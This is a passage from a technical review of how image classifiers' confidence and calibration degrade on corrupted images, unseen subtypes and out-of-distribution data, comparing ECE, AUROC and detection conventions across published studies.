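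In the 2019 comparison, ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest ECE when the corruption was heavy. An ensemble of ten is also a larger model, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size was the reason. Doubling the number of filters in a plain network improved neither its accuracy nor its calibration under medium or heavy corruption. A more likely reason is that the members of an ensemble can disagree. If one network answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.95 and another answers "cat" with 0.95, their average confidence in either class is at most 0.5. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit.

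On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was slightly worse than temperature scaling, and its ECE hardly changed between the lower quartile and the median. The ensemble may have started out slightly underconfident, in which case losing some accuracy would at first have improved its calibration. ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

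Ovadia and colleagues also tested their networks on images from unrelated datasets. No class is correct for such images, so they reported confidence and entropy instead of ECE. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. For LeNet networks trained on handwritten digits, the unrelated images were letters in various typefaces (Not-MNIST), and most methods gave high confidence and very low entropy. For CIFAR-10 networks, they were house numbers from SVHN. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods on these, although it had done worse than ensembles and dropout on corrupted images. A method's rank on degraded pictures is therefore a poor guide to its rank on unrelated ones. The order also varied between datasets. Stochastic variational inference was best on shifted digits, but the researchers found it difficult to get to work on ImageNet.

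In another test, a convolutional network sorted DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, and the test set included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given at 90% confidence or more were right. That percentage pools sequences from known and unknown classes, so it depends on how many unknown ones the researchers included.

The image networks in this study started from random weights and were trained on a single collection of labelled pictures. Many later networks start from weights learned on far larger collections and often respond differently to shift, so the 2019 figures are best read as a historical baseline.

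### Unfamiliar ages, breeds and species

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, studied pictures of normal quality that show subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data. These pictures lack the obvious defects of badly corrupted ones. Li and Hoiem had in mind a developer whose images are less varied than those of the eventual users, such as a company that trains a face classifier on photographs its own employees gathered.

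For each of three tasks, *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* divided an existing dataset by an attribute and trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on photographs of places, on only one side. Besides ECE, the paper introduced E99, a simple measure of dangerous mistakes. E99 is the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 99%, so it should be below 1% for a well-calibrated network. The results below combine the published table with the E99 figures from the appendix of the 2018 preprint. Each arrow points from familiar to unfamiliar images.

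| Task | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Error rate | ECE (points) | E99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Ages 18 to 59 | Younger and older people | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 | 0.5% → 6.0% |
| Cat or dog | 20 dog and 9 cat breeds | 5 other dog and 3 other cat breeds | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 | 0.4% → 5.3% |
| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile | Half of the ImageNet classes in each group | The other half | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 | 1.3% → 8.7% |

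Herptiles are reptiles and amphibians. Someone who accepted every answer above 99% confidence would have been wrong about one in 17 unfamiliar faces, compared with roughly one in 210 familiar faces.

The tables do not include mean confidence, but if every bin was overconfident, the fall in mean confidence equals the fall in accuracy minus the rise in ECE. For the three tasks, accuracy fell by about 12, 8 and 19 points, and by this estimate confidence fell by only about 2, 1 and 5.

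Li and Hoiem's fourth task was recognizing everyday objects. They kept the unfamiliar images as similar to the familiar ones as they could while still using different datasets, training on one collection of Flickr photographs and testing on another. ECE rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points, and E99 from 0.2% to 0.5%. Changing the dataset is therefore not enough to cause severe overconfidence, and how novel the images are appears to matter.

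Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar images, reduced calibration error on unfamiliar ones but left most of it. For faces, it reduced ECE from 1.3 to 0.4 points on familiar ages and from 10.9 to 8.7 on unfamiliar ages. It had more effect on extreme mistakes, lowering E99 on unfamiliar images to between 2.2% and 2.6% in the three tasks. An ensemble of ten scaled networks lowered it to between 1.0% and 1.3%, close to the level expected of a calibrated network. On unfamiliar faces, the ensemble had the same error rate as the single network, so the benefit there came entirely from better confidence estimates. However, E99 doesn't count how many answers reach 99% confidence, so a method can lower it by giving fewer answers at that level.

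Li and Hoiem expected to do better by raising the temperature for images that a novelty detector marked as unusual. This made almost no difference, and they suspected that their tuning images contained too little novelty for choosing how much to raise it. When they tuned the method on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, it had a lower log loss than the ensemble. They therefore suggested collecting a small validation set from a different source than the training images.

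### Unseen subtypes in five architectures

*BREEDS* (2020), the source of the Living17 collection, applies the same idea more systematically. It uses the ImageNet hierarchy to build broad classes and puts different subtypes of each class into training and testing. This creates a controlled shift without altering any image or collecting new ones. The researchers also gave the tasks to people and found that the change of subtypes didn't significantly affect their performance. People can therefore still recognise the right answer, which they can't always do with a heavily corrupted picture.

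Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, a preprint from August, measure calibration in this setting. They call the topic unexplored, which overlooks the work of Li and Hoiem on breeds and species and that of Roschewitz and colleagues on Living17. But they cover much more ground, with five datasets and a direct comparison with corruption. Their datasets are these:

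- **ImageNet-25**: 25 broad classes such as dog, fungus and footwear, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out.
- **Living-17** and **Nonliving-26**: two tasks from *BREEDS*, with two subtypes of each class in training and two held out.
- **iNaturalist-25**: 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and 3,427 held out.
- **CIFAR-100**: its 20 broad classes, with 60 of the 100 fine classes in training and 40 held out.

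The researchers trained five architectures: AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012; ResNet-18 and ResNet-50; ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional design; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On the small CIFAR-100 images they used only AlexNet and ResNet-18, which makes 22 combinations in all. Every network in the main experiment started from random weights and learned only the broad labels. A photograph of a beagle, for instance, would be labelled simply "dog". The researchers did not use the held-out subtypes for training, model selection or fitting temperatures.

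On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 classified 91.0% of images correctly when it had seen their subtypes in training, with a mean confidence of 93.4% and an ECE of 2.5 points. On unseen subtypes, accuracy fell to 60.7% but mean confidence fell only to 82.3%, and ECE rose to 21.7 points. Per 1,000 images, the network's confidence implied 66 errors on seen subtypes, where it made 90, and 177 errors on unseen subtypes, where it made 393.

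The ECE of 21.7 is almost the same as confidence minus accuracy (21.6), as one would expect if the network was overconfident in nearly every bin. Su and colleagues found the two nearly equal in every combination they tested. ECE can therefore be split into confidence and accuracy, as the next table does for ResNet-50 on four datasets and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column divides the fall in confidence by the fall in accuracy, so a network whose confidence fell as much as its accuracy would score 100%.

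| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence | ECE (points) | Confidence fall ÷ accuracy fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 | 37% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 | 27% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 | 42% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 6.2 → 33.8 | 31% |

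Across all 22 combinations, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points and confidence by 2 to 16, while ECE rose by 5 to 28. The last column ranges from 21% to 44%. Su and colleagues write that confidence "barely follows" accuracy, which fits the lower end of that range better than the upper. ECE rose least on iNaturalist-25, by 5 to 9 points, because the networks lost less accuracy there, not because their confidence was more responsive. They may have lost less because many of the unseen species had close relatives among the thousands in training.

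Choosing the network with the lowest ECE on unseen subtypes sometimes means choosing a less accurate classifier. On ImageNet-25, AlexNet had a lower ECE than ConvNeXt-T (21.4 points against 25.4) but was also less accurate (51.3% against 61.3%). The gap in ECE was larger on iNaturalist-25, where AlexNet had an ECE of 9.1 points at 61.2% accuracy and ConvNeXt-T had an ECE of 19.9 points at 69.6%.

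Most of a network's high ECE on unseen subtypes can also be present already on familiar ones. The transformer's ECE on iNaturalist-25 was 29.0 points for unseen species, but it was already 21.8 for species from training. Transformers usually start from weights learned on large collections, but this one was trained from scratch, and it was the least accurate network on familiar images in three of the four datasets it was tested on. Its poor calibration may be due more to training from scratch than to the architecture.

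These results don't depend on how the researchers drew the bins. Half of the answers for unseen subtypes on ImageNet-25 had a confidence above 93%, which put them all in the top bin of 15. Such crowding can make ECE unreliable, so Su and colleagues repeated the calculation with bins that held equal numbers of images. The rise in ECE changed by at most 0.7 points. Log loss and the Brier score, which need no bins, also worsened in all 22 cases. Each published figure comes from a single training run, but a second run from different starting weights gave similar gaps.

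### Damage and novelty at the same loss of accuracy

Corrupting images also makes networks overconfident, so unseen subtypes might be no different from any other shift that lowers accuracy. Su and colleagues tested this by comparing corrupted images with unseen subtypes at an equal loss of accuracy. The losses have to match because a shift that lowers accuracy more will normally lower confidence more too.

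They applied all 15 standard corruptions, at all five severities, to the images of familiar subtypes. Then they found the severity at which each corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. If unseen subtypes lowered accuracy by 30 points, for example, and a certain blur lowered it by 25 points at level 3 and 35 at level 4, the matching severity would be halfway between those levels, and they would read off the fall in confidence there. They left out any corruption whose accuracy losses across the five levels did not bracket the target, and averaged over the rest.

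| Dataset | Corruptions used | Fall in confidence under corruption | Fall in confidence for unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Average | | 17.3 points | 9.9 points |

For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points for damaged images and 9.9 points for unseen subtypes. The direction was the same on all four datasets. How far confidence falls therefore depends on the kind of shift as well as the loss of accuracy.

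Su and colleagues conclude that the network lowers its confidence on visibly damaged pictures but not on unseen subtypes. The figures support only a difference of degree, because confidence fell more than half as much on unseen subtypes as on corrupted pictures. Confidence also fell too little on the corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-25, corruption lowered accuracy by about 30 points and confidence by 18.6, which would add roughly 12 points to the ECE of an overconfident network, compared with about 19 for unseen subtypes. This agrees with the 2019 finding that corruption is enough to harm calibration.

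The comparison isolates the effect of corruption better than the effect of novelty. The corrupted pictures are degraded copies of the familiar ones, so only their quality differs. The pictures of unseen subtypes are different pictures, and on ImageNet-25 they come from a part of ImageNet outside the usual 1,000 classes. They might be harder or less accurately labelled for reasons unrelated to novelty. This is less of a worry for Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where both groups of subtypes come from the same 1,000 classes, and the difference also appears there. The result for iNaturalist-25 is weaker because it depends on only three corruptions. The researchers ran the comparison only on ResNet-50.

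### Attempts to correct or detect the problem

Temperature scaling reduced ECE on unseen subtypes on every dataset, but by very different amounts. For ResNet-50, with temperatures fitted on held-out images of familiar subtypes, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | ECE on seen subtypes, before → after | ECE on unseen subtypes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 1.4 | 21.7 → 17.8 |
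| Living-17 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 → 1.6 | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 10.3 → 1.4 | 19.3 → 8.3 |

Temperature scaling helped most on iNaturalist-25, where the network was already clearly overconfident on familiar species. The fitted temperature was 1.65, which also corrected much of the overconfidence on new species. On ImageNet-25, the network was nearly calibrated on familiar subtypes, so the fitted temperature was only 1.2 and did little to improve calibration on unfamiliar ones.

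Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which fits separate numbers for each class. They write that it improves calibration most on familiar images and carries over worst to unfamiliar ones, but their table doesn't support this. Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling on both familiar and unfamiliar images in ImageNet-25, and worse on both in the other three datasets.

They then fitted a temperature directly on the unseen subtypes, using labels that nobody would have in practice. The best temperatures, between about 2 and 3, reduced ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. A single temperature could therefore correct most of the average overconfidence. But the same temperatures raised ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10 points by making the network underconfident. No single temperature suited both groups, so a user would have to know which images show unseen subtypes.

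Standard detectors did little to identify images of unseen subtypes. Each detector was scored on how often it ranked a random image of an unseen subtype as more novel than a random image of a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. Low confidence, the simplest signal, scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the three ImageNet-based datasets and 0.56 on iNaturalist-25. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, it caught 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes, and 6% on iNaturalist-25. The Mahalanobis distance from an image's feature vector to the nearest class centre did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45 to 0.47. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to label images "dog" learns to ignore the differences between dogs, so it represents a new breed much like the familiar ones.

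Confidence also became less useful for ranking answers. On ImageNet-25, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.93 for familiar subtypes to 0.78 for unseen ones. It fell by similar amounts on the other datasets, except iNaturalist-25, where the drop was 0.05. ECE does not measure this loss, and a better temperature is unlikely to reverse it. Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes, so Su and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that no temperature can reverse the loss.

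### How many subtypes the network has seen

The average for ImageNet-25 conceals enormous differences between classes. The researchers sometimes speak of "calibration collapse", a large rise in calibration error because accuracy falls and confidence doesn't follow. The term has no agreed threshold, but a few of these classes would meet any reasonable one:

| Class | Subtypes in training | Accuracy, seen → unseen | ECE (points) |
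|---|---|---|---|
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0% → 32.7% | 4.8 → 33.2 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% → 19.3% | 7.6 → 60.0 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3% → 82.0% | 4.5 → 9.8 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% → 49.7% | 2.9 → 27.5 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% → 91.3% | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 1.4 → 2.2 |

Overconfidence on new subtypes was usually greatest in classes with few subtypes in training. Across the 25 classes, the rank correlation between the number of training subtypes and overconfidence was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. But the number of subtypes is only a rough guide to an individual class. Overconfidence was much lower for amphibians than for vegetables, although amphibians had fewer subtypes, and it was lower for beverages, which had only one, than for bears or big cats. Some of the big cats may have been classified as cats, which are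 a separate class in the set.

The ECE for a single true class can be above zero even if the network is perfectly calibrated overall, because the network computes its confidence without the true label. But this effect is also present for familiar subtypes, where most classes had an ECE below 9 points, so it cannot account for errors of 60 or 80 points.

Classes with many subtypes also have more training images, so the correlation alone would not show that variety is the cause. Su and colleagues therefore trained new networks with one, two, three or four subtypes per class and the same number of images per class. As the number of subtypes rose from one to four, accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, and ECE fell from 32.5 to 25.8 points. The difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes shrank at every step, from 30.6 to 22.6 points. With this training recipe, greater variety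 therefore reduces overconfidence on new subtypes.

Because the networks were overconfident almost throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of their mean confidence. By this estimate, confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% to 72% as training variety increased, so calibration improved only because accuracy rose even more. For each percentage point of accuracy lost between seen and unseen subtypes, confidence fell by about 0.4 points, whether training had included one subtype per class or four. Greater variety therefore doesn't seem to have made the networks better at lowering their confidence when accuracy fell.

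### Partial help from pretraining

To test how much the results depended on starting from random weights, Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-25 experiment with a ResNet-50 already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They froze its weights and trained only a new last layer for the 25 broad classes. The held-out subtypes are not among the 1,000 classes, so they remained unseen.

| Measure, unseen compared with seen subtypes | From random weights | Pretrained |
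|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Fall in confidence | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Detection by distance in feature space (0.5 is chance) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Pretraining removed about a third of the rise in ECE, and here confidence did become more responsive. New subtypes also became easier to detect because their feature vectors lay further from those of familiar images.

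Unlike the original, the pretrained network had learned the 1,000 fine labels as well as the broad ones, had seen classes outside the 25, and had most of its weights frozen. A separate experiment makes the fine labels and the freezing less likely explanations. On CIFAR-100, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, the researchers trained networks from random weights on the fine labels of the familiar subtypes, then froze the networks and added a new last layer for the broad classes. This changed the rise in ECE by less than 6 points in either direction, and by less than 1 point in seven of the 12 cases. The broader range of images may therefore be what helped, although nobody has tested that on ImageNet-25.

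With these pretrained weights, the network's confidence also became more responsive to unseen subtypes and less responsive to corruption, which brought the two responses closer together. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen subtypes, up from 0.37 without pretraining, and by 0.56 points on corrupted images, down from 0.76. (The figure of 0.76 is higher than the roughly 0.6 implied by the matched comparison, probably because Su and colleagues averaged the corruptions differently.) The weaker response to corruption accounted for more than half of this convergence.

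## Experiments with images that have no right answer

If a network can only answer dog, cat or horse, every answer it gives for a wolf is wrong. The same is true of all near-OOD and far-OOD images, and researchers disagree on how to score the network's confidence in such answers.

### ECE when every answer is wrong

The most direct approach is to count every answer as an error. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, and the gap in each bin is the bin's mean confidence:

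$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{mean confidence}$$

The choice of bins makes no difference, and ECE adds nothing to what the mean confidence already shows.

ECE also cannot fall below 1/K on these images, where K is the number of classes, because softmax confidence cannot. The minimum is 10 points with ten classes, 1 point with 100 and 0.1 points with 1,000. A ten-class network reaches its minimum only by giving every class a probability of 0.10 on every image. Its confidence cannot go any lower, yet on familiar images an ECE of 10 points would usually count as poor calibration.

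Proper scores have the same problem. Log loss uses the probability of the correct class, and these images have no correct class. A researcher can still compute a Brier score by setting the target to 0 for every class, but its minimum is again 1/K.

### Four ways to score the same confidences

Counting every answer as wrong makes sense for a system that acts on all its answers, because treating a wolf as a dog is a mistake however confident the system is. For systems that can decline to answer, *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) adds an "unknown" class, which is the correct answer for every OOD image.

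The usual way to use such a class is a rule called reject-or-classify. A separate novelty score measures how unusual the image seems. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is "unknown" with a confidence of 1. Otherwise the network gives its normal answer, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set the threshold to reject the most unusual 5% of familiar validation images. On a set made up only of OOD images, the rejected ones have no gap between confidence and accuracy, so

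$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{share accepted} \times \text{mean confidence of the accepted images}$$

This ECE can reach zero, which the first convention does not allow.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that the rule always rejects with complete certainty. They instead relabel the most unusual 5% of the validation images as "unknown" and, without using any OOD images, fit a curve that turns the novelty score into one extra logit. Softmax then runs over K + 1 classes, so the network can assign a probability of, say, 60% to "unknown". When the novelty score was based on the largest logit, the change lowered ECE from 40.3 to 37.0 points on NINCO, a near-OOD collection for ImageNet, and from 22.6 to 17.3 on iNaturalist, a far-OOD one.

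A third convention keeps the original classes but treats maximum uncertainty as the correct output. Kong and colleagues, who worked with text classifiers, define good calibration on OOD data as a probability of 1/K for every class. Mean confidence minus 1/K, the lowest possible confidence, is a simple measure of the distance from this ideal. The ideal is easier to defend for house numbers than for near-OOD images. As Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1, so even an ideal digit classifier should not give every digit equal probability for such letters. It also seems reasonable for an animal classifier shown a wolf to give "dog" a higher probability than "horse".

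Many researchers drop ECE for these images and instead report AUROC, the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) uses ECE for calibration and AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, and reports an ECE of 1.0 points and an AUROC of 0.802 for its own method. Kong and colleagues point out that AUROC cannot measure calibration, because a network may rank the images well and still give high confidence to the unfamiliar ones. They tested on texts and scored detection at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and below, so a network did well only if its confidence in unfamiliar texts was low.

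A small invented test shows how much the convention matters. Two ten-class networks each process ten familiar and ten unrelated images, with these confidences:

| | Familiar images | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | six at 0.99, two at 0.80, two at 0.50 | four at 0.95, three at 0.65, three at 0.35 |
| Network B | ten at 0.99 | ten at 0.90 |

For the "unknown" convention, suppose each network rejects any image on which its confidence is lower than on every familiar image. Network A then rejects three of the ten unrelated images, and network B rejects all of them.

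| Convention | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, every answer wrong | 68.0 points | 90.0 points | A |
| Distance from uniform output | 58.0 points | 80.0 points | A |
| ECE with an "unknown" class | 57.5 points | 0 points | B |
| Detection AUROC | 0.78 | 1.00 | B |

The first three figures are all in percentage points, and two are called ECE, but they measure different things. Network A would be better for someone who reads confidence as a probability, and network B for someone who can set a threshold using familiar images. A reader who has only one of these figures cannot work out the others.

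### Measured confidence on scenes, digits and noise

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) published early measurements of confidence on unfamiliar images and made confidence the standard baseline for detecting them. They trained 40-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on photographs of scenes and on random noise. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 72% on scenes and 77% on noise. Counting every answer as wrong gives ECEs of 72 and 77 points. The CIFAR-100 network averaged 56% on scenes and 77% on noise. They also measured 91% on noise, but for a digit classifier without convolutional layers.

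The CIFAR-10 network was even more confident in its mistakes on familiar images, with a mean of 80%, so high average confidence was not limited to unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidence partly to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. They concluded that confidence is misleading as a probability but useful for ranking, since the AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar images was between 0.88 and 0.97 in these four tests.

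Hein and colleagues later tested more combinations. They used a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and ResNets for the other datasets, all with weight decay, which is known to reduce overconfidence.

| Training images | Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 0.883 |
| | Clothing | 65.4% | 0.972 |
| | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2% | 0.996 |
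| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.856 |
| | Classrooms | 73.8% | 0.872 |
| | House numbers | 80.0% | 0.850 |
| | Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 0.718 |
| | House numbers | 57.0% | 0.710 |
| | Smoothed noise | 61.4% | 0.672 |

As one might hope, the digit classifier was less confident on photographs than on letters. The CIFAR-10 network, however, was more confident on house numbers than on the photographs in CIFAR-100, and more confident still on noise. Semantic distance alone therefore does not determine mean confidence.

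Hein and colleagues then trained networks to be less confident on noise. Half the images in each training batch were noise, and the training pushed the network's output on them towards equal probabilities for all classes. In the stronger version of the method, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to lower that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced mean confidence on images of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%. Mean confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images and rose slightly on images of classrooms, from 73.8% to 74.5%. The method worked well on the noise it was designed for and on house numbers, but not on images whose structure was closer to that of the training photographs.

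In two further tests, the researchers tried to produce the highest possible confidence on noise. When they altered noise images to raise the confidence of the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, its mean confidence reached 100.0%. They also multiplied the pixel values of noise images until confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. This test followed from their theorem that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction as an input grows without limit. After they returned the pixels to the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. These results show that such high confidence on noise is possible, but an operator is unlikely to meet such images by accident.

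### Near, mid and far in the benchmarks

In the OpenOOD benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the far sets for CIFAR-10 contain handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes. These images differ from CIFAR-10 in style as well as class, so a detector may do better on them because it responds to style rather than because the classes are more distant. Yang and colleagues report that critics made a similar complaint about early benchmarks.

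For ImageNet, version 1.5 of the benchmark has two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far sets, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested four novelty scores on all five. The table gives the percentage of images that the reject-or-classify rule wrongly accepted as belonging to a known class:

| Novelty score based on | NINCO (near) | SSB-hard (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
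|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 77.2 | 84.8 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 58.6 |
| Simplified features (ASH) | 67.6 | 83.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 34.6 |
| Distance to class centres | 30.8 | 47.2 | 16.5 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73.3 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 10.5 | 55.3 |

With every score, the error was higher on both near sets than on any far set. Distance to class centres looks by far the best for near images, but its error on familiar test images was 34.1%, compared with 25.2% for the largest logit, probably because the rule rejected many of them. A detector can always do well on OOD images by rejecting more images of every kind.

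In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted collections of images into near, mid and far groups by measurement rather than judgement. They compared the collections using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Two of their four measures treat each collection as a whole, and the other two compare its images with the individual training classes. A clustering algorithm then assigned the collections to groups.

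Researchers compared 20 scores by how well each ranked unfamiliar images below familiar ones that the network had classified correctly. The best scores depended on how far the unfamiliar images were from the familiar ones. For VGG-13, a convolutional network, scores computed from the logits did best on near images, and scores based on the position of the feature vector became more competitive on mid and far ones. Ordinary softmax confidence was among the best scores for finding mistakes on familiar images, but it was not the best for detecting unfamiliar ones. The pattern was different for a vision transformer, so results from one type of network may not carry over to another.

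Merging the mid and far groups hid some of these differences. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for best on the merged group. When the groups were kept separate, one score led on mid images and two others led on far images. The test collections were scenes, textures and house numbers, so "near" means the nearest of these and may not match the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD.

### Why an easily detected group can include very confident answers

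Far-OOD images are usually easier to detect than near-OOD ones, yet some of them get extremely high confidence. Both can be true because a group's average confidence does not determine how widely its confidences vary or how they rank against those of familiar images.

A network with lower average confidence on unfamiliar images can still be worse at distinguishing them from familiar ones. On house numbers, the CIFAR-100 network tested by Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 57.0%, compared with 80.0% for the CIFAR-10 network, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.710 against 0.850. Its mean confidence on familiar images was also lower, at 75.1% against 94.9%, so its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more. Even within a single network, the images with higher average confidence can be easier to detect. The CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and Gimpel was more confident on noise than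 on scenes, but noise was slightly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.95.

The spread of confidence matters because a few extreme images barely affect either figure. Suppose the network assigns a confidence of 0.95 to half the familiar images and 0.75 to the other half. It assigns 0.85 to all the near images, 0.40 to 98% of the far images, and 0.999 to the remaining 2%.

| | Near images | Far images |
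|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 85% | 41% |
| AUROC against familiar images | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Share accepted at a threshold of 0.90 | 0% | 2% |

The far images are much easier to detect overall, but the only unfamiliar images that pass the threshold are far ones. Raising the threshold does not help, because it would exclude every familiar image before it excluded the last far one.

Mean confidence can hide very high confidence on some images. On grey photographs, the digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.996 and a mean confidence of only 49.2%, but its confidence on some photographs was as high as 99.60%. Their histograms show another case. After the stronger noise training, the CIFAR-100 network had a mean confidence of 1.3% on noise altered to raise its confidence, barely above its minimum of 1%. But the alterations either raised confidence to 100% or had no effect.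 If the other images were all at the minimum, about 3 in 1,000 must have reached 100%.

The ImageNet results also show high confidence on both near and far images. Dividing ECE by the share of images that the reject-or-classify rule accepted gives the mean confidence on those images. With the largest logit as the novelty score, this was about 56% for Textures, a far set, and 52% for NINCO, a near set, although the rule accepted fewer images from Textures.

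### Detectors that recognise a dataset

Some detectors use examples of unfamiliar images to learn how to combine several signals. Researchers usually fit such a detector on part of an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset and test it on the rest. This guards against memorising individual images, but the detector may still learn to recognise the dataset, for instance from the look of its images.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted each detector in two ways, once on half of the dataset it would be tested on and once on other OOD datasets only. The test images and the familiar images were the same both times. The tests covered 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent:

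| Detector | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: other datasets | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear detector on 13 summary signals | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear detector on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the linear detector on all features seemed to beat the reference score by 9.78 points, but the gain was only 2.52 points when the dataset was new to it. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points became a loss of 6.14. Tuning a single number on a separate validation dataset, as researchers often do, barely inflated the scores.

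Lee and Kang traced the effect to information about which class an image resembles. They gave one detector an image's distances to all the class centres in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Only the first could learn that a certain dataset lies near a certain class. With 13 inputs each, the inflation on ImageNet was 11.45 points for the first and 2.27 for the second.

For linear detectors, they derived a formula for the loss:

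$$\text{loss of separation} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Here Δₜ is the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of dataset t, measured in feature space and scaled by the spread of the features. θₜ is the angle between this displacement and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. If every unfamiliar dataset lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and a detector fitted on the other datasets would lose nothing. Across 274 combinations of network and input on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

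In this formula, the loss at a given angle grows with the length of the displacement, so fitting and testing on the same dataset can exaggerate how much easier distant datasets are to detect. If a detector is fitted and tested on textures, a high AUROC is weak evidence that it would detect other far-OOD images.

Softmax confidence is not fitted on unfamiliar images, so this inflation does not affect the AUROC figures for the normally trained networks of Hendrycks and Gimpel or of Hein and colleagues. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also set the thresholds for their near and far comparison without OOD images, but they used only two near collections and three far ones, and individual collections differ greatly. With distance to nearest neighbours as the novelty score, the rule accepted 10.5% of Textures and 58.5% of iNaturalist, although both are far sets. This 48-point difference is more than three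 times the difference between iNaturalist and NINCO, a near set. Separating the effect of distance from the peculiarities of each dataset would require many collections at each distance and a detector fitted on none of them.

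## Proofs about why confidence stays high

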